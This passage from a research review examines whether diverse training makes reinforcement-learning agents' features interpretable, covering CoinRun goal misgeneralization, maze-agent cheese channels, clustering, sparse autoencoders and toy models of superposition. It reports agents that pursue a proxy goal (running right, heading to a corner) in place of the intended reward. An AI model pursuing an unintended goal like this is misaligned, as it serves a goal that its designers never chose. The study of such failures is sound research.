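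## Later studies of agents trained on varied games

Since 2020, researchers have examined other agents trained on many generated levels, usually to find out what the agents were pursuing. None of these studies set out to test the diversity hypothesis, and none compared how readable the features were in agents with more and less diverse training. They are case studies, but some are relevant to what "diverse enough" can mean. The most important one concerns CoinRun itself, where agents with very varied training ignored the coin when it was moved.

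### CoinRun agents that run past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 levels of the Procgen version of CoinRun for 200 million time steps. (jbkjr and Langosco had posted an early account of the project.) In every training level, the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall. The researchers then put the coin in a random place the character could reach. The agents still handled enemies and obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

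The researchers call this kind of failure goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but appears to pursue a goal other than the one that training rewarded. Unlike agents that have merely memorized their training levels, these agents played well on new ones, but they went right instead of seeking the coin. Going right and going to the coin had earned the same reward in training, so training gave them no reason to prefer the coin.

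An agent that ignores the coin will still sometimes bump into it, so Langosco and colleagues estimated how often an agent would miss a coin it couldn't see. Their agents missed the coin less often than that, so they may have been weakly attracted to it. *CoinRun* (2023), a separate replication with the same number of levels and time steps, also reports a small difference, with its agent taking the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. The difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava and at not getting stuck.

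A little variety in training was enough to change this behaviour. When just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, agents missed the coin much less often in the test, and a larger share reduced misses further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which agents trained with coins spread evenly over only the rightmost 20% of the level could then cope with coins anywhere.

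Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the coin affected the value function by comparing its estimates on 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, but the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. Maps of the pixels that most influenced the estimates highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin, though the researchers say the coin may still have had some influence.

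The policy had learned simply to move right, which is slightly different from what the value function had learned. In a version of the game where the character could pass through the end wall, the agent kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall, even though the value estimate peaked just before it. This is another reason not to treat features chosen for their effect on the value estimate as an account of how the agent acts. The mismatch appeared even though the agents had trained on plenty of levels.

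### What became of the coin feature

These results seem to conflict with Hilton and colleagues' finding of a coin detector that raised the value estimate. The goal misgeneralization study also ran Hilton and colleagues' published agent on levels with a moved coin, and that agent ignored the coin too, so a difference between agents does not seem to explain the conflict.

The team then used Hilton and colleagues' tools on these altered levels. The coin generally no longer received positive attribution. When the team factorized the attributions again to extract features, they no longer found a single clear coin feature. Coins now appeared in the examples for several features, and the examples for some of these features also included buzzsaws or coloured ground. The team called this part of the analysis inconclusive, but it suggested that how the agent detected coins depended on their surroundings.

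Jacob Hilton replied that the agent was undoubtedly best described as trying to reach the end of the level, but he had several reservations about the analysis of the feature. The agent had trained on the original CoinRun, but the altered levels came from the Procgen version, which lacks the painted velocity squares. The screens were therefore unfamiliar in more ways than the team had realized, and some of the change in the features may have been unrelated to the coin.

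The team also used the altered levels both to choose the feature directions and to calculate the attributions, so the factorization might have missed the original coin direction if it still influenced the value weakly on those levels. Hilton suggested choosing the directions on ordinary levels and then measuring their attribution on altered ones. He also warned that a feature can have dataset examples full of coins even if it gives coins only a small weight, so several features with coins in their examples are not necessarily several coin detectors.

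Even if the coin's attribution does fall, there are two possible reasons. The early part of the network may respond less to a coin in unfamiliar surroundings, or the same response may have less effect on the later part. Hilton thought the cause was probably a mixture of both.

The distinction matters for the diversity hypothesis. If the early part responds less, the feature was something like a detector for coins beside walls, and people called it a coin detector because they had only seen coins beside walls. If the change is in the later part, the feature detects coins in general, but the agent uses it narrowly. Researchers could test which is true by moving the coin in the original version of the game and recording how strongly the original coin direction responds.

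### Diversity in what?

CoinRun's generator varies the layout of its levels widely, and agents trained on them have readable detectors for the objects they contain. But the generator always puts the coin at the end of the level, and the agents did not learn to seek the coin. Langosco and colleagues conclude that layout diversity isn't enough to prevent goal misgeneralization and that "diversity of a different sort is needed".

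This doesn't refute the hypothesis, which predicts that features will be readable, not that the agent will learn the intended goal. But it shows that judging whether training was "diverse enough" requires knowing which properties of the game varied and whether they varied independently, not just how many levels there were. A buzzsaw can appear early or late in a level, with or without an enemy nearby, so a feature that reliably predicts trouble from buzzsaws has to respond to something about the buzzsaw. The coin always comes with a wall and the end of the level, so even a hundred thousand more levels of the same kind would not separate them.

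In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues showed the same thing for appearance. They trained an agent in mazes where the reward was a yellow diagonal line, placed at random so that the agent couldn't rely on its location. When they then offered the agent a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Colour and shape had always gone together in training, so a unit that detected yellow and one that detected lines would have responded to the same screens. Someone labelling either unit from training examples would probably have called it a goal detector.

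Because the level generator's code specifies what varies, researchers can predict which features should be general before looking at any. For example, agents trained with 2% random coins should have a coin feature that works in any surroundings, and agents trained with none should not. Comparing these two groups would change only how the coins are placed and keep the number of levels the same. This would be a much more precise test than adding levels, which changes the variety of everything the generator randomizes at once.

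### Channels that track the cheese

Specifying diversity in this way works less well for a maze-solving agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained on 100,000 generated mazes. In each maze, a mouse looks for cheese, which during training was always somewhere in the top right 5 by 5 squares of a 25 by 25 grid. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied this agent's behaviour and internal workings when the cheese could be anywhere.

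The agent seemed to have two goals. Mini and colleagues collected about 5,000 mazes in which the mouse had to choose between a route to the cheese and a route to the top right corner. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Three distances predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy: the distance from the cheese to the corner, the path length from the point of choice to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the point of choice to the cheese. The straight-line distance mattered even after allowing for path length, which suggests that seeing cheese nearby draws the agent towards it.

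A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid, for 32,768 activations in all. The researchers looked at this layer on mazes with the cheese in different places and found 11 channels in which the active spot followed the cheese.

To test whether the agent used these channels, they replaced the 11 channels' activations with those from another maze. If the channels matter only because they locate the cheese, the swap should redirect the agent only when the cheese is in a different place in the other maze. Across 200 mazes, the swap changed the agent's most likely move at the point of choice in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place, and in 11% when it was in the same place. So the channels influence the agent mostly by conveying where the cheese is, but also somewhat through other features of the maze.

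The researchers could steer the mouse too. They set a single activation in one of the channels to a high value, as if there were cheese at that spot, and the mouse often went there. They measured the effect with

(p₁ × p₂ × ... × pₙ)^(1/n)

where the p's are the probabilities that the agent assigns to each of the n moves on the direct path to the chosen square. Taking the nth root stops long paths from scoring low merely because they are long. In 13 by 13 mazes with no cheese, the average over all squares was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Putting real cheese on the square worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of finding cheese. The buzzsaw detector in CoinRun was also only part of the agent's means of detecting buzzsaws.

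Some interventions worked in only one direction. Mini and colleagues calculated the difference between the layer's activations with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting this difference made the agent much less likely to go to the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the top right corner drew the agent there, but subtracting it did not keep the agent away.

The cheese channels are very easy to interpret, and they work throughout the maze, although training put the cheese in at most 25 of the 625 squares. This suggests that a feature doesn't need variety in training in every respect in which it generalizes. The network's design probably explains the result. A convolutional layer applies the same filters at every position, so a filter that learns to recognize cheese in the corner recognizes it everywhere.

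The "only if" half of the hypothesis should therefore require diversity only where the network's design doesn't already make features general. The design might also explain why the agent detected distant cheese but often didn't pursue it. The dense layers near the output have separate weights for each position, so what they learn about cheese in the corner may not carry over to cheese elsewhere. Mini and colleagues did not test this explanation.

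Games also differ in how much variety it takes to correct the behaviour. In CoinRun, coins in the last fifth of the level were enough, but in the maze, Langosco and colleagues found that agents kept using location as a cue until the region containing the cheese was quite large. Mini and colleagues had access to 15 networks, with training regions ranging from a single square to 15 by 15 squares, but concentrated on the one trained with the 5 by 5 region. Looking for cheese channels in the other 14 and repeating the swaps would show whether variety in position affects the detector, how the agent uses it, or both.

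Finding that a network contains information about the cheese is much weaker evidence than these interventions provide. *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability* (2024) applied linear probes to a maze agent with a modified architecture. These probes are simple classifiers that read a fact from a layer's activations. On 2,000 mazes with cheese at one particular square and 2,000 with none, probes on most of the main layers were about 99% accurate, but so was a probe on the first convolutional layer, which has barely begun to process the image. The high scores probably reflect how easy cheese is to see more than anything the agent learned from varied mazes.

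### Grouping screens by what the agent is doing

People can also try to interpret an agent by sorting the situations it meets instead of naming its units. Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2024) did this for four Procgen games, including CoinRun, in *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games*. They wanted to know whether agents naturally group screens by meaning, for example by grouping all the moments before a jump to a higher ledge, however different the screens look.

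Their agents were not ordinary ones, however. Zhang and colleagues added a small network that compresses the activations for each screen to a point on a plane, and a module that assigns the point to one of eight clusters. These additions trained along with the agent, on the combined loss

L = L_agent + c(500 × L_map + L_cluster)

L_agent is the usual reinforcement learning loss. L_map penalizes compression that distorts the distances between screens, L_cluster draws the cluster centres towards nearby points, and c grows as the agent improves. The policy also received the cluster number as an input.

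The researchers report that this joint training packs the points in a cluster more closely together, and that the effect spreads back to the agent's main activations. When they plotted a standard CoinRun agent's activations in two dimensions, they saw no clear clusters, so the clusters are at least partly a product of the altered architecture. This weakens Zhang and colleagues' claim that agents form clusters inherently, although the standard agent's activations could still have a meaningful order that the plot doesn't show.

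Fifteen people judged the clusters. Each watched clips, sorted by cluster, from two of three games (CoinRun was not among them) and rated three statements from 1 to 5: the clips in a cluster consistently showed the same skill, the clips matched the description supplied, and the skills helped the rater understand the agent's decisions. The average ratings ranged from 4.10 to 4.50.

These ratings are high, and they come from more people than the two who rated the CoinRun features. But the raters had no other clusters for comparison. Dividing a platform game into eight stages by the character's position might also produce clips that people find coherent, and the raters knew from the supplied descriptions what to look for.

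In Ninja, training led the network to group screens that look less alike. The average pixel difference between a screen and the average image of its cluster rose from 88 before training to 142 after. In Jumper, it rose only from 105 to 110. Training also made the agent switch clusters less than half as often from one screen to the next in FruitBot and Jumper, but the rate hardly changed in Ninja.

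The clusters also showed the same kind of shortcut as in CoinRun. One Ninja cluster contained moments when the agent approaches the mushroom at the far right of the level. Zhang and colleagues found that the agent entered this cluster when the right-hand wall came into view, whether or not it could see the mushroom. In one episode, the agent went back and forth on a ledge for a long time with no mushroom in sight. In Jumper, where a radar points to the carrot that the agent must find, they erased the carrot from a screen and the cluster stayed the same.

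In both games, a person could easily describe the cluster as "touching the carrot" or "going for the mushroom" and be wrong about why a screen belongs to it. This is because the cue and the goal went together in every training level. A shortage of levels isn't the reason, since the agents trained on the full range of levels on the easy setting. Zhang and colleagues did not train any agents on a small set of levels, so their results can't show whether diversity makes clusters easier to describe.

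### Sparse autoencoders and a game with a fixed maze

Sparse autoencoders are now a common tool for finding features in language models, where a single unit often helps represent several unrelated things. As part of a student research programme at MIT, DuPlessie applied them to agents that play Ms. Pac-Man, in *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks’ Effectiveness*. Unlike CoinRun, Ms. Pac-Man starts every game in the same maze.

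DuPlessie trained 24 small deep Q-networks for 20,000 games each. These agents estimate the future reward for each possible action and usually take the one with the highest estimate. Their average scores ranged from 358 to 2,411 points. For each agent, DuPlessie trained an autoencoder on the 512 units of the second-to-last layer. Each autoencoder had 2,048 features and could use only 50 on any one screen.

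Between 70% and 85% of the features were dead, meaning they never became active in a sample of 2,500 games. In some earlier work on language models, dead and almost-dead features together made up 10% to 50%. DuPlessie examined some of the live features by hand, judging whether the screens that activated a feature had something in common and whether its effect on the agent's action suited those screens. Most features that were active neither too often nor too rarely were interpretable, but a large minority were not. DuPlessie concludes in the slides *Characterizing Interpretable Features of Reinforcement Learning Models* (2025) that the agents had fewer interpretable features, and more dead ones, than expected from work on language models.

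This may support the diversity hypothesis. An agent that always starts in the same maze can rely on facts about that maze, so it has less need for general features. DuPlessie describes a feature that fits this explanation well. It is most active when the character is leaving the bottom right corner after picking up a power-up there, and it discourages moves down or to the right. This is useful in a familiar maze, where the agent has already collected many of the points in that corner, but it would be of little use if the maze were new every time.

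But the same example is hard to reconcile with the "only if" half of the hypothesis. DuPlessie considers it an excellent example of an interpretable feature, which seems right, since people can say when it is active and its effect makes sense. Yet it is tied to one place in one maze. The memorized background objects in CoinRun might be equally easy to describe to someone who knew the levels. Everyone knows the level when there is only one maze, and that familiarity may be the only difference between a readable feature and an unreadable one in such cases.

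The dead features are weaker evidence than they seem, because a dead feature is just an unused entry in the autoencoder's dictionary and doesn't show that part of the agent is unreadable. If an agent needs only about 400 features to play, about 80% of the entries in a 2,048-entry dictionary will be dead, however readable the rest are. DuPlessie raises this possibility among others, including that the autoencoders failed to generalize. The agents with the best scores tended to have 400 to 550 live features, while those with many more or fewer did worse. This relationship was statistically significant (p = 0.015) but explained only a third of the variation in scores.

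The comparison with language models was also uncontrolled. The two kinds of model differ in size, architecture, training method and inputs, so the variety of their training is only one of many possible causes. A comparison with the CoinRun agent would be little better, since that agent used a different learning algorithm and Hilton and colleagues examined a different kind of layer by a different method. Ms. Pac-Man also has some variety. DuPlessie made some of the agents' actions random and repeated others by chance so that the agents couldn't simply memorize a winning sequence of moves.

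A controlled test would train one copy of a network on a single maze and another on many generated mazes, then apply identical autoencoders to both. Procgen includes a suitable game, Chaser, which is modelled on Ms. Pac-Man but generates its mazes. The test would need to measure the share of live features that people can interpret, not the number of dead features.

It should also score the network's own channels, because an autoencoder doesn't necessarily find clearer features. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) describes using one on an agent for Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The researchers scored each feature by how accurately it matched the agent's actions, using the F1 score, which penalizes both false alarms and misses. The autoencoder's features scored 5.9% lower on average than single channels, and probes that combined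 all the channels did about as well as single channels. The network already had a channel for each of these concepts, so an autoencoder had little to disentangle.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) confirms by intervention that such channels matter in a Sokoban agent. Some channels represent the directions the agent plans to move boxes. On a 40 by 40 level, the plan in these channels faded after 10 to 15 squares and the agent failed. When the researchers adjusted the network's weights so the plan could spread further, the agent solved the level. These channels are readable features that represent something more abstract than an object. Hilton and colleagues mostly failed to find such features in CoinRun. Sokoban requires planning many moves ahead and CoinRun does not, so the demands of the task may matter as much as the variety of the levels.

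Researchers could score the features against a fixed list of concepts, as in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, whose list includes action patterns that depend on the current rule. For the maze test, the list should contain general concepts, such as a ghost approaching from the left, and concepts tied to a place, such as having cleared the bottom right corner. The hypothesis predicts that the features of agents trained on many mazes will match more of the general concepts. If the features of agents trained on one maze match as many concepts overall, but different ones, then diversity changes which concepts the features represent but not whether people can interpret them.

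## Theory: when small networks store examples and when they store features

The case studies describe what particular agents learned, but not why a network sometimes learns general features and other times memorizes its training examples. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic have studied this question in networks so small that the researchers can plot everything the networks store. These networks store whole examples when there are few of them, and store the features that make up the examples once there are many. The diversity hypothesis makes a similar claim about CoinRun. But the same research gives a reason to expect single units to become harder to interpret in a more varied world.

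### How features share dimensions

A layer with 32 units might seem able to represent at most 32 features. In superposition, it represents more than that by giving them overlapping directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated this with a network that squeezes a list of n numbers, x, into a shorter list of m numbers, h, and then tries to reconstruct the original:

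h = Wx

x' = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each number in x is one feature. W is a table of weights, and its column Wᵢ is the direction that represents feature i in the compressed list. Wᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped, and the network uses it to reconstruct the features from the compressed list. The constants in b shift each output up or down, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

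The inputs are artificial, so the researchers know exactly which features exist. Each feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimizes the average of

Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x'ᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. In a real network, a sparse feature would be something that is usually absent, and an important one would be something that matters a lot to the task.

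In the smallest case, the network has to store two features in a single number. It can use W = [1, 0], which stores the first feature and ignores the second, or W = [1, −1], which stores the first as a positive number and the second as a negative one. With W = [1, −1] and b = 0, an input of (0.8, 0) gives a hidden number of 0.8. WᵀWx is then (0.8, −0.8), and ReLU turns this into (0.8, 0), which matches the input. An input of (0, 0.5) also comes back unchanged. This method fails only when both features are active. For example, an input of (0.8, 0.5) gives a hidden number of 0.3 and an output of (0.3, 0).

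Whether sharing is worthwhile depends on how often such collisions happen. Let p = 1 − S be the chance that a feature is active, and let the first feature have importance 1 and the second importance I. If the network drops the second feature, its best constant output for that feature is the average, p/2, and the expected error is I(p/3 − p²/4). If the features share, errors occur only when both are active, with probability p². Each output is then off by the smaller of the two feature values, whose square averages 1/6, so the expected error is (1 + I)p²/6.

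| Chance that each feature is active | Importance of second feature | Error if the network ignores it | Error if the features share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.3333 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.1042 | 0.0833 |
| 50% | 0.1 | 0.0104 | 0.0458 |
| 10% | 1 | 0.0308 | 0.0033 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.0031 | 0.0018 |

Sharing is about nine times better when two equally important features are each active 10% of the time. It is worse when both are always active, or when they are active together fairly often and the second isn't important enough to justify the errors it adds to the first. Elhage and colleagues found that trained networks switch abruptly between sharing and not sharing as sparsity and importance change. Without ReLU, a network never gains from sharing, because errors like the −0.8 above stay in the output.

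To measure how much room each feature gets, Elhage and colleagues define its dimensionality as

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where ‖Wᵢ‖ is the length of the feature's direction and Ŵᵢ is the same direction scaled to length 1. The numerator measures how strongly the network represents the feature. The denominator measures how much all the features, including this one, overlap with its direction. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1, an ignored feature scores 0, and each feature in the pair above scores 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. If five equally important sparse features share two dimensions, they settle at the corners of a regular pentagon, and each gets roughly 2/5 of a dimension.

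In this network, rotating the hidden list makes no difference to the output, so training does not favor features that line up with single units. Elhage and colleagues therefore also studied a version with a ReLU on the hidden layer, where rotation does change the output. With 10 features and five hidden units, most units tended to represent one feature each when the features were denser, and more units represented several as the features became sparser. Some networks contained both types of unit. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

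### A network with few examples stores the examples

Elhage and colleagues trained their network on an unlimited supply of inputs. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained the same network on a fixed set of T examples in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*. Earlier hints of a link between overfitting and interpretability partly motivated them. Two of them, Shan Carter and Chris Olah, had worked on the CoinRun study.

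They used 10,000 equally important features, each of which was zero 99.9% of the time, so a typical example had about 10 active features. The hidden list had only two numbers, so they could plot everything on a page. They scaled every example to length 1 to make memorization easier, and trained each network for 50,000 steps, using the whole training set at each step and a mild penalty on large weights. They chose these settings to produce an extreme version of the effect.

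With small training sets, the 10,000 feature directions looked like a messy scatter. But when Henighan and colleagues plotted where the network put each training example, the examples formed a regular polygon with one example at each corner. They measured the room given to an example with the same formula as before, using its hidden numbers hᵢ in place of a feature's direction:

D = ‖hᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(ĥᵢ · hⱼ)²

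Each example got an equal share of the two dimensions, 2/T.

It may seem strange that two numbers can store so many examples. The trick depends on the examples having almost nothing in common. With these settings, any two examples have only about a 1% chance of sharing an active feature, so in a small training set nearly every active feature belongs to a single example. The network can place the examples evenly around a circle of radius r and point each active feature towards the example it belongs to. The features of an example then respond most strongly at that example's position and a little less at its neighbours' positions. Negative constants in b cancel the response to the neighbours, and what remains is exactly the right output if

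r² = 1 / (1 − cos(360°/T))

The radius is about 1.2 for five examples and 6.8 for 30. With unlimited numerical precision, any number of non-overlapping examples would fit. But the network has learned only to recognize its training examples, so it can't reconstruct new ones.

With large training sets, the network instead stored five features in a pentagon and largely ignored the other 9,995. Those five features account for only about 0.05% of a typical input, but what the network learned about them also works on new examples.

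### The peak between the two regimes

For each training set size, Henighan and colleagues trained four networks on different examples and averaged their test loss (their error on new examples). The loss peaked at sizes between those where the networks stored examples and those where they stored features, so over part of the range, networks trained on more data did worse.

This is a form of double descent in which the training set grows rather than the model. A common explanation is that a model with only just enough capacity to fit every example has to fit them in a convoluted way, which can make its predictions on new examples very wrong. A model with spare capacity can fit the same data more smoothly, and a model trained on much more data can't fit every peculiarity. *Double Descent Demystified* analyses the effect in ordinary linear regression and finds that the peak in test error disappears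 if any one of three contributing factors is missing.

Researchers often see double descent when some training labels are wrong. The toy network had no wrong labels, but Henighan and colleagues suggest that compression had a similar effect, since two numbers can't represent 10,000 features without error. They also found double descent in networks with longer hidden lists, and in some regions a larger network did worse. The effect was stronger when the penalty on large weights was weaker.

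Two outside researchers repeated the work. Marius Hobbhahn found the peak with a tenth as many features and with other loss functions. Adam Jermyn found the same regimes, but his networks began storing features at about 20,000 examples rather than 5,000. His test losses also reached 5,000 at intermediate dataset sizes, compared with about 1.01 in the original. Neither he nor the original team could explain the differences. So the pattern seems fairly robust, but the number of examples at which it occurs does not.

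Jermyn also investigated what determines that number. A stronger penalty on large weights did not make networks switch to storing features earlier, as it should have if they switched because they could no longer fit all the examples. When he varied the sparsity, networks switched once each feature appeared about 10 times in the training set, plausibly because a network can only distinguish features after training on them in different combinations. This pattern was less clear for networks with longer hidden lists.

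In July 2023, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, a set of informal research notes, revised this account. The researchers had been unable to work out what the network was storing when it was trained on roughly 1,000 to 10,000 examples. After trying various learning rates, they concluded that training had got stuck, which is a particular risk with only two hidden numbers. Storing examples gave the lowest training loss up to about 500,000 examples, after which storing features became better.

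Above about 1,000 examples, the examples overlapped too much for the network to store each one separately, so it increasingly stored clusters of examples that shared features. This makes the distinction between memorizing and generalizing less sharp, because a cluster of examples that share a feature is already something like a crude version of that feature.

At 500,000 examples, each feature has appeared about 500 times rather than 10. Jermyn's rule therefore describes when imperfectly trained networks switch to storing features, not when doing so becomes the better solution. Oddly, less successful training led to general features sooner. Similarly, within single training runs, some networks with 10,000 examples briefly learned general features and then lost them. It is unclear from the July notes whether the peak in test loss remains with better training. The peak probably isn't just an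 artifact of poor training, because Henighan and colleagues also found it in networks with longer hidden lists, which trained more consistently.

### Storing both at once

Jermyn also tested the effect of repeating examples. He trained a network on 30,000 examples, enough for it to learn general features, and included one example five times. The network stored that example and four features, instead of a fifth feature. When more than five examples were repeated often enough, the network stored five of them and no general features.

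A rough calculation indicates how many repeats are enough. Suppose active features have an average size of A. A feature appears in about T(1 − S) examples, so storing it improves the total loss by about A × T(1 − S). An example has about n(1 − S) active features, so storing one that occurs R times improves the loss by about R × A × n(1 − S). Storing the example is better if

R > T/n

With 30,000 examples (T) and 10,000 features (n), the threshold T/n is three repeats. This calculation leaves out constant factors. In Jermyn's experiments, the threshold was closer to 0.4 × T/n for larger training sets and higher than T/n for smaller ones.

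Hilton and colleagues ask whether hard-to-interpret features persist when training is diverse. The toy network is relevant to this question because it still memorizes items that occur often enough, even when the rest of the training data varies.

### What this implies for CoinRun

None of these experiments involved a game, so applying their results to CoinRun is an inference. Suppose levels correspond to examples and objects to features. An agent trained on 100 levels has enough capacity to store each one. As the number of levels grows, storing them all takes more capacity and each stored level is useful less often, whereas a buzzsaw detector is useful wherever there is a buzzsaw. With 100,000 levels, detecting objects should be the better use of the network. With an intermediate number, the agent should store some levels and some object features, which may be why interpretability lagged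 behind success.

The repeated examples may explain why CoinRun's objects and its graphics might end up in different regimes. The game's few drawings are like examples repeated an enormous number of times, so memorizing them would help even with unlimited levels. This is a possible mechanism for the part of the hypothesis about levels of abstraction.

But the toy network's numbers don't match CoinRun well. The toy network has 10,000 features, each of which appears in one example in a thousand, while CoinRun has only a few kinds of object, which appear all the time. Buzzsaws probably appear far more than 10 times even in 100 levels. By Jermyn's rule, that should be enough for the agent to learn a buzzsaw detector, and perhaps the agent trained on 100 levels has one that the ratings missed.

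Memorization also helps the value function in a way that does not apply to the toy network. The toy network only has to reproduce its input, and the features contain all the information required for that. A CoinRun agent can improve its value estimate by memorizing how long each level is, even if it detects objects perfectly.

CoinRun shows no clear sign of double descent either. Success on unseen levels rose with every increase in the number of training levels. Success rates don't measure the error of the value function, though, so a peak in that error could have gone unnoticed.

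### Orderly features that aren't about objects

When the toy network stores examples, its feature directions look like noise, but one can see a simple arrangement by looking at how it represents the training examples instead. Henighan and colleagues' plots for small training sets are at least as tidy as their plots for large ones. It would be wrong to call such a network uninterpretable just because its features make no sense as general features.

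Hilton and colleagues' raters may have been in this position. If the agent trained on 100 levels had a feature meaning "level 37, about halfway through", they would have seen fragments of scenery and given the feature a low score.

Researchers should be able to tell stored levels apart from features that nobody can understand. They could run the published agents on their training levels and calculate the dimensionality of each level, using its average activations as hᵢ. The first dense layer would be a good one to test, because it combines information from the whole screen and has 256 units, enough for 100 levels to have a direction each. If the agent stores levels, the directions for different levels should be well separated, and many features should make sense to someone who has a list of the levels. Features that match neither objects nor levels would be better evidence for the "only if"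 half of the hypothesis.

### More levels or more kinds of things

Superposition suggests that the effect of diversity on interpretability depends on what becomes more diverse. Adding levels to CoinRun doesn't add objects or make existing ones rarer, because all the levels come from the same generator. In the toy network's terms, Hilton and colleagues increased the number of examples (T) without changing the number of features (n) or their sparsity (S). Both the theory and their hypothesis predict that this makes a network more likely to store general features.

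Making the world itself more varied, for example by giving a game 1,000 kinds of object, adds features and makes each one absent more of the time. Both changes favour superposition, so single units should become harder to read even if the network represents every object perfectly. This gives reason to doubt Hilton and colleagues' hope that existing methods will become easier to apply as models learn more complex tasks. The features may still be readable as directions spread over many units, but these directions take more work to find.

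CoinRun's object layer seems to have little superposition, since each NMF direction was almost entirely a single channel. This makes sense if 32 channels are enough for the few things the agent needs to detect. The layer's activations also pass through a ReLU, which in the toy network encouraged features to line up with units.

The evidence isn't conclusive, because a one-hot direction shows only that a feature uses one channel, not that the channel has only one feature. The coin channel, for example, also responds to the square that shows the character's speed. NMF also picks out just a few strong directions, so weaker features could overlap in the same channels without appearing in the results. Some of the buzzsaw signals that survived the editing test might be stored this way.

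If CoinRun mostly avoids superposition, it may be an unusually favourable place to test the hypothesis. Researchers could check this by keeping the number of levels fixed while adding new kinds of obstacles, each needing a different response. The theory predicts that single channels would become less readable after enough kinds were added, and that networks with more channels would take more kinds to reach that point. If channels stayed as readable, superposition would be less of a threat to the hypothesis than the toy network suggests.

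### Whether size could replace diversity

The toy results offer only limited support for the speculation by Hilton and colleagues that size might substitute for diversity through double descent. They show that test loss depends on the size of the network as well as the number of examples. But if Jermyn's explanation is right, a network learns general features once its training data contains them in enough different combinations, and enlarging the network doesn't add combinations to the data. If a coin and a wall appear together in every training level, a larger network still has no evidence that they are separate things.

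Training a larger network might still favour simpler solutions among those that fit the data, and these could use features such as buzzsaw detectors rather than scraps of scenery. So size may help where the training levels contain enough information but don't force the network to use it. But more capacity also makes memorization easier. A large enough network could store both the objects and the scenery of every level, and a person looking at its most influential features would see a mixture.

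Evidence from reinforcement learning is scarce. Veselý, Todorov and Sabatelli (2025), in *On The Presence of Double-Descent in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, report preliminary signs of double descent in agents of varying size. They measured policy entropy, which is high when an agent spreads its choices over many actions, and saw a clear double descent curve over the course of training. But policy entropy doesn't measure whether people can interpret the agent's features. Song and colleagues compared 16 networks trained on 100 CoinRun levels and found that the larger ones didn't consistently do better on new levels. The speculation has little support at the sizes tested so far, though nobody seems to have rated the features of increasingly large agents trained on the same few levels.

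### Recovering the true variables

Identifiability theory is a more mathematically precise approach to a related question. It assumes that a network's observations come from true variables, such as a robot's position and speed. The variables are identifiable if the network's features must match the true variables up to a simple transformation, such as a linear one. *Skill Learning via Policy Diversity Yields Identifiable Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (Reizinger, Mucsányi et al., 2025) proves a result of this kind for agents that learn a diverse set of skills.

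They study a method known as Contrastive Successor Features, in which an agent practises without any reward from its environment. The method gives the agent a skill z, a list of numbers of length 1, and an encoder φ turns each observation o into a list of features. If the next observation is o', the agent earns

[φ(o') − φ(o)] · z

so it has to change its features in the direction of the skill. Meanwhile, the encoder learns to make it possible to work out the skill from the change in features. Reizinger and colleagues call a policy diverse if an ideal observer could always infer the skill from two consecutive states.

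Their proof also needs several other conditions:

- There are enough different skills to cover every dimension of the true state s.
- For each skill, changes in the true state cluster around the skill's direction, with probability proportional to exp(κ z · (s' − s)), where κ controls how tightly. Over all skills together, the changes point in every direction equally often.
- Different states always produce different observations.
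- The encoder is flexible enough to find the best possible solution, and training does find it.

If these conditions hold, then φ(o) = As, where A is a fixed table of numbers. Each feature is therefore a weighted sum of the true variables, with the same weights in every state.

Reizinger and colleagues tested this on simulated robots, where the simulator supplies the true variables. They fitted the best linear map from features to variables and measured how much of the variation it explained. The match was strong when the agents observed the state directly. For an agent that saw only pixels, the features still matched well, but changes in the features matched less closely. A robot given only a small fixed set of skills explored less, and its features matched the variables less well, as the theory predicts.

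This supports the general idea that a learner needs enough variety to discover what its world consists of. It also clarifies that variety is useful when different skills have distinguishable effects. Reizinger and colleagues prove that an agent that chooses all its actions uniformly at random isn't diverse in their sense, because it behaves the same way under every skill.

But the theorem doesn't prove any part of the diversity hypothesis. It concerns variety in what an agent does in one environment, not in the levels it encounters. It assumes a special training objective, whereas the CoinRun agent learned only from rewards. It also requires the features to have at least as many dimensions as the true state. When Reizinger and colleagues used fewer, the features no longer matched the state linearly, but the agents still did well on new tasks. An agent can therefore have useful features without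 recovering the true variables.

Recovering the variables doesn't make the features readable either. Suppose the true state consists of a position and a speed, and a network's two features are position + speed and position − speed. Anyone who knows this can recover both variables exactly, so the features meet the requirements of identifiability theory. But neither feature tracks anything a person would naturally name, and the screens that strongly activate position + speed would include both slow robots far to the right and fast ones near the middle. With dozens of variables, each feature could mix all of them. Reizinger and colleagues could undo the mixing because they had the true values of the variables from the simulator. For CoinRun, those values could come from the game's code, but a person looking only at image patches wouldn't have them.

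## Tests outside reinforcement learning

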